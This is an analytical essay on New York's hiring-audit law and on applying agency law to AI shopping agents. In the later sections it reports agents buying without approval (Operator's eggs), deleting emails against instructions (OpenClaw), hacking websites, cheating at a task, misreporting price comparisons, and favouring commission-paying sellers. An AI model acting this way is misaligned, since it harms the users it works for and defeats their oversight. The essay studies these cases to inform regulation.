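The law has since moved against race-conscious methods. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling did not concern employment, but the 2022 paper had relied on an idea from the Court's older admissions cases, that a protected characteristic may count as a "plus" in someone's file. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

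Federal policy changed faster. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action, and in April he told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII lets private plaintiffs bring disparate-impact claims. Employers can therefore still be sued from both sides, even though federal agencies now mainly favor one.

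The safest part of the hiring papers now is the one that ignores group membership, because an employer can treat scores of 82 and 79 as a tie for everyone. But *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that hiding race and sex from a model won't prevent discriminatory effects and makes them harder to detect. Stanford HAI gives the example of Amazon's résumé-reviewing model, which did not distinguish between men and women but marked applicants down for mentioning women's colleges. An employer can measure such effects without using race or sex to choose anyone, which is roughly what New York City requires.

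### New York's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The pass rates from New Haven's lieutenant's exam would give ratios of 0.54 for black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. An employer whose tool produced those ratios would have to publish them but could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, because the city set no minimum ratio.

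The city specified how to calculate the ratios in an audit but not what counts as passing. Many readers would compare the ratios with 0.8, the figure in a 1978 federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to treating the guideline as the legal test, and say that popular fairness software has added to the confusion by building in the rule. Salem and colleagues add that an employer can satisfy the rule without addressing errors in the scores.

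Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report is ignoring the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

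Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about tools covered by the law, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

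These results support the fear that audits become a formality, but they only partly test Desai and Kroll's proposal. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish audit results but doesn't require anyone to build tools that produce evidence. A dated statement from every employer, listing the software it uses on applications and explaining why the law does or doesn't apply, would have removed much of the uncertainty in *Null Compliance* without any cryptography. Someone would still have had to read the statements, and the Comptroller's findings suggest the city might not have.

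Some AI companies also voluntarily give access to outside evaluators, as Anthropic did in October 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These evaluators can look for problems that no statute has defined, whereas a New York auditor can comply with the law by producing a table of selection rates. But because the access is voluntary, the company can limit what evaluators see or publish.

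## AI agents, agency law and the limits of self-regulation

Unlike a lending model, which only produces a score, an AI agent can spend a user's money or write to strangers in her name, so its mistakes may reach other people before anyone checks them. Desai has studied such software with Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe what could go wrong when AI agents shop for people. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue at greater length that the ordinary systems of online commerce already prevent much of it. They use agency law to identify the problems, but they don't want courts to treat software as if it were a human agent.

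### The calls for control

Desai and Riedl were answering several legal scholars. In "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" (*The Atlantic*, 2024), Jonathan Zittrain imagined an AI agent phoning in a bomb threat after a student asked it to help with a boring class. He also worried about agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them, which he compared to space junk. He wants agents to carry labels, much like number plates.

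In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that much of the law depends on intent, which software lacks. A company might therefore escape liability for defamation, for example, by giving a person's job to a program. They propose judging the program's conduct by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. Desai and Riedl accuse them of talking about software as if it were human. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Desai and Riedl also want to focus on people and companies and concede that Ayres and Balkin end up doing so.

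In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents don't transfer well to software. Bonuses and fines don't motivate it, and people can't keep up with it well enough to supervise it. He proposes three principles instead. Inclusivity means that agents should consider interests beyond a single user's. Visibility means identifying and monitoring agents and logging what they do. Liability should fall on developers, deployers or users, depending on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it.

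Desai and Riedl are not always fair to Kolt. They say he believes alignment means serving a single person's goals, but he describes this as the traditional view and criticises it as too narrow, because an agent that serves one user perfectly may harm everyone else. They also read him as trying to apply the common law's methods to AI agents, which he expressly declines to do. They were working from a manuscript, so later revisions may explain some of these differences. Their complaint that his principles are too general for an engineer to build to is more justified. For instance, Kolt asks whose interests an agent should serve but says he doesn't try to answer.

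### What a human agent owes

Agency law involves a principal, an agent who acts for her, and the third party the agent deals with. Suppose a manager tells her assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. He can send it for $75, $100 or $150, and he chooses the $150 service. She never mentioned $150, but he could reasonably believe she would accept it, so he had implied authority and she has to reimburse him. If she had set a limit of $100, he might have to pay the other $50 himself.

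The agent also owes the principal loyalty. If the principal sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty, she doesn't have to list in advance every way he might take advantage of her.

A seller who deals with an agent needs to know who will pay. If the agent reveals whom he represents and has authority to make the deal, the contract is between the seller and the principal. If he conceals the principal's identity, or lets the seller think he is buying for himself, the seller can hold him to the contract too. That liability gives the agent a good reason to disclose the principal, though the law doesn't require him to.

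### Why software should not be a legal agent

Agency law assumes that the agent has consented to the relationship and fears being sued or dismissed. Software can't consent, and lawsuits and dismissal don't deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to avoid them.

Desai and Riedl also fear that companies would exploit the comparison with human agents. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's defence, which included the suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Desai and Riedl expect more such arguments if the law starts to treat software as a person, because companies would use its separate status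 to limit their own liability.

*Moffatt* is a good warning against treating software as a legal person, but a weak argument against applying agency law to it. The law ordinarily holds a company to what its human agents tell customers with its apparent authority, so Air Canada would probably also have lost if an employee had made the same mistake. Kolt gives a better reason for caution. A principal's liability for the harm an agent does can depend on how closely she controls the agent, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

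The law could also give software duties without making it a person. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that AI agents have duties but no rights, and that the law require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Desai and Riedl's worry about liability shields is a weaker objection to this proposal, since the developer would still be accountable for the design.

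### How commerce restrains a shopping agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it sends some of that text to other systems as requests, usually through APIs. Whoever runs the receiving system decides what a request must contain and can refuse it.

Desai and Riedl illustrate this with Marla, a historian who asks her AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million, a figure taken from a real case in 2011, when a book about flies reached that price on Amazon. The agent sends Marla's details to the seller's purchasing API, which requests approval from her card company. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed to buy the book.

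The card company stopped the purchase because Marla couldn't pay, not because she didn't want a $24 million book. If her limit were $10,000, the same check would let her agent spend $9,000 on a book she thought was worth $40. Desai and Riedl mention other protections, including spending caps, alerts for large purchases, and chargebacks, which reverse a payment. These are useful, but Marla has to set the cap in advance or notice the purchase in time. A seller who delivered the right book at the advertised price would also have a decent argument against a chargeback.

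Safeguards have already failed to stop small errors by AI agents. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler reported in the *Washington Post* that OpenAI's Operator agent had bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. He learned of the purchase from a credit card notification. OpenAI had said Operator would ask before any significant or irreversible action.

Desai and Riedl expect competition to reduce such errors, because sellers and banks can turn away a company whose agents cause too many returns. This seems right for errors that lead to complaints.

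Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment as a restraint, calling it "a strong, under-recognized barrier to rogue AI Agents". It usually means training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model so that its answers score well. A model trained this way will probably refuse to plan a bomb threat. Even if it didn't, it would need a telephone service to make the call, and the main commercial ones require an account that identifies the customer.

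### What agents have done in practice

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office. People persuaded Claude to sell goods at a loss, and it turned down an offer far above cost and stocked tungsten cubes in a fridge meant for snacks. Desai and Riedl cite the experiment as proof that agents make mistakes, but it also shows a limit of their main argument, because payment checks can't stop an agent from steadily losing money on sales if the payments are valid.

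Some agents don't need a shop's API, because they read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Desai and Riedl reply that these agents still have to get past identity checks. But if an agent works in Marla's own browser, she may already be logged in. The shop then knows whose account it is dealing with, but not whether Marla or her software is clicking.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised a similar issue. Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising its shopping agent as a human visitor. In March 2026 the court relied on a federal computer-crime statute to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction, a pretrial order that did not decide the case. Desai and Riedl say the outcome matters less to them than the fact that sites will want to know when an AI agent is visiting. But Amazon's need to go to court suggests that its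 technical barriers were not enough.

Outside commerce, there is often no third party, such as a bank, that can refuse an agent's request. OpenClaw, an agent program released while Desai and Riedl were writing, can run almost any command on its user's computer. They acknowledge that this lets it bypass barriers that depend on which APIs an agent knows about. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw had deleted her emails against her instructions.

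Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026). Desai and Riedl take some comfort from the results, because malicious users initiated all the malicious behaviour, often with considerable effort and sometimes without success. The results are reassuring about whether agents turn malicious unprompted, but less so about whether alignment prevents misuse, since Desai and Riedl report that the participants succeeded in many cases. The study is indirectly relevant to commerce, because a shopping agent also deals with strangers who would gain by misleading it.

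A more serious challenge comes from several studies showing that AI agents can hack websites on their own, which Kolt cites and counts among the harms that have already materialised. The studies are weak evidence about shopping agents, since users don't ask them to hack websites, but they count against the general claim that authentication and value alignment will contain an agent. Desai and Riedl mostly assume that an agent needs the cooperation of the systems it uses, and an agent that can hack a website may not need that cooperation.

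An agent may also cheat at its user's task. Desai and Riedl describe a hypothetical chess program whose only goal is to win. If it can only move pieces, it will try to win within the rules, but if it can act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent and make illegal moves to win in ways its programmer never wanted. A shopping agent could claim to have compared prices when it hadn't, and payment checks wouldn't detect this. Desai and Riedl say that established companies align their models more rigorously than newer competitors do, so the risk may depend on whose agent a shopper uses.

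### The agent that works for someone else

Desai and Riedl's most useful example involves no malfunction. A user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and it buys one for $350. An identical phonograph was available for $300, but the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive seller, perhaps for a commission. The user got what she asked for below her limit, so she has no reason to complain, and the card company sees a valid payment. But a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

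In another version, the agent picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which matches values from the model's training. Some users would gladly pay $50 for that, but the agent should have asked first.

The way companies set up their products can create such conflicts. The company that deploys a model usually gives it hidden instructions, called a system prompt. As of February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant steers a customer away from a competitor's product. This is reasonable because customers expect a shop's own assistant to promote the shop, but it becomes a problem when a company offers the agent as the shopper's representative. Desai and Riedl report that one AI shopping service, Daydream, takes a 20 per cent commission on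 the sales it drives.

Riedl and Desai called this kind of harm "previously unaddressed" in 2025. That overstates its novelty, since Anthony Aguirre and colleagues had written about loyalty in AI systems in 2020, and the 2026 article cites them. Kolt also discusses the problem and suggests a rule that would presume an agent disloyal unless it could show how its actions served the user. Desai and Riedl add a simple case that an engineer could test.

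### Loyalty, disclosure and explanations

Their first remedy is to add loyalty to the values that developers train into models. The user's interests would come first, except where the law forbids what she wants. Without that exception, a perfectly loyal agent would help its user commit fraud. *Law-Following AI* calls such agents "AI henchmen".

Training alone won't make an agent loyal, though. In the phonograph example, the maker wants the agent to prefer the more expensive seller and can instruct it to do so. A loyal model would have to disobey its maker, who would then have little reason to use it. Desai and Riedl recognise part of this difficulty. They suggest that the order of priority may sometimes have to favour the user and that companies may need to separate competing services.

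Riedl and Desai also want AI agents to identify themselves to third parties. Their 2025 example is bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant might welcome an agent acting for a regular customer and refuse one acting for a reseller, but only if it can tell them apart. In that paper they wanted each agent to reveal whom it represents, and suggested that courts might hold developers liable for hiding it. In 2026 they put more weight on just revealing that an AI agent is involved, and noted that agency law doesn't require even this.

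Desai and Riedl object to Zittrain's proposed number plates for AI agents, arguing that bad actors would ignore a legal requirement. But bad actors could ignore a voluntary standard even more easily, and a legal duty would at least give a restaurant or shop something to enforce.

Desai and Riedl's most original proposal is that an agent should explain itself before it acts. In the document example, it might say that it plans to pay $150 because the user called the job urgent and set no limit. The user could then set one. They accept that explanations may not reflect how a model really reached its decision, as with the model that described carrying the one. This matters less before a purchase than after it, because the user can check the price and the seller without relying on the agent's reasons. She still won't learn about the $300 phonograph unless the agent mentions it. And if she has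 to approve every step, the agent might save her little work, so they want more research on when an agent should ask.

### Soft law and its limits

Desai and Riedl prefer to begin with soft law, meaning standards that create expectations but that government doesn't directly enforce. Engineers can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and a statute written too early might lock in the wrong requirements. They don't rule out legislation, and among their suggestions is a safe harbour, a law that would limit the liability of companies that passed rigorous tests. They think avoiding conflicts of interest may be a requirement clear enough for companies to design for and show they have met.

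A tester could check the phonograph case by repeatedly giving an agent the same task, with two sellers offering identical goods, and varying which one pays a commission. If the agent tends to favour whoever pays, it fails. But a pass would apply only to the instructions the agent had during the test, and the company could rewrite them the next day. Desai and Riedl also hope for mathematically provable tests, but these are hard to imagine for a large language model, whose behaviour they say is difficult or impossible to predict from its parameters. A company could prove more about ordinary code placed around the model, such as a rule that blocks a purchase if the agent has already found the identical item for less. It would need to keep audit logs to show that the rule was running.

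The 2025 paper gives two examples of successful self-regulation. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system to combat counterfeit goods, which helped it win a lawsuit brought by Tiffany. YouTube built a system to detect material that infringed copyright, and a plaintiff then sued only over material posted earlier. Both companies went beyond what the law required, which reduced their legal exposure.

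But these companies were acting under the threat of lawsuits from wealthy owners of trademarks and copyrights. A shopper who has unknowingly overpaid by $50 isn't going to sue. Desai and Riedl note that it is unclear how strong product liability for AI software will be, since software vendors have often been able to disclaim responsibility. If companies face little liability, a safe harbour gives them little reason to take the tests.

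Desai and Riedl's earlier work also gives reasons to doubt self-regulation. They cite their 2024 article on copyright and generative AI, *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, for the legal and ethical errors companies made in building such systems. They refer to it in the 2025 paper when they say that OpenAI and Meta apparently ignored the law on training models with copyrighted material, and again in 2026 when they criticise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for wanting to release software and see what people did with it. If companies behaved this way when copyright law was already binding, it is hard to see why they would give up commissions to follow a voluntary standard.

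Legislatures could pass binding rules before anyone has worked out how to align a language model. They could require any company that offers a shopping agent to disclose its commissions to users and show them the cheapest identical item the agent found. This would put the duty on the company, where Desai and Riedl say responsibility belongs, without treating the software as a person. Engineers could still decide how to comply.
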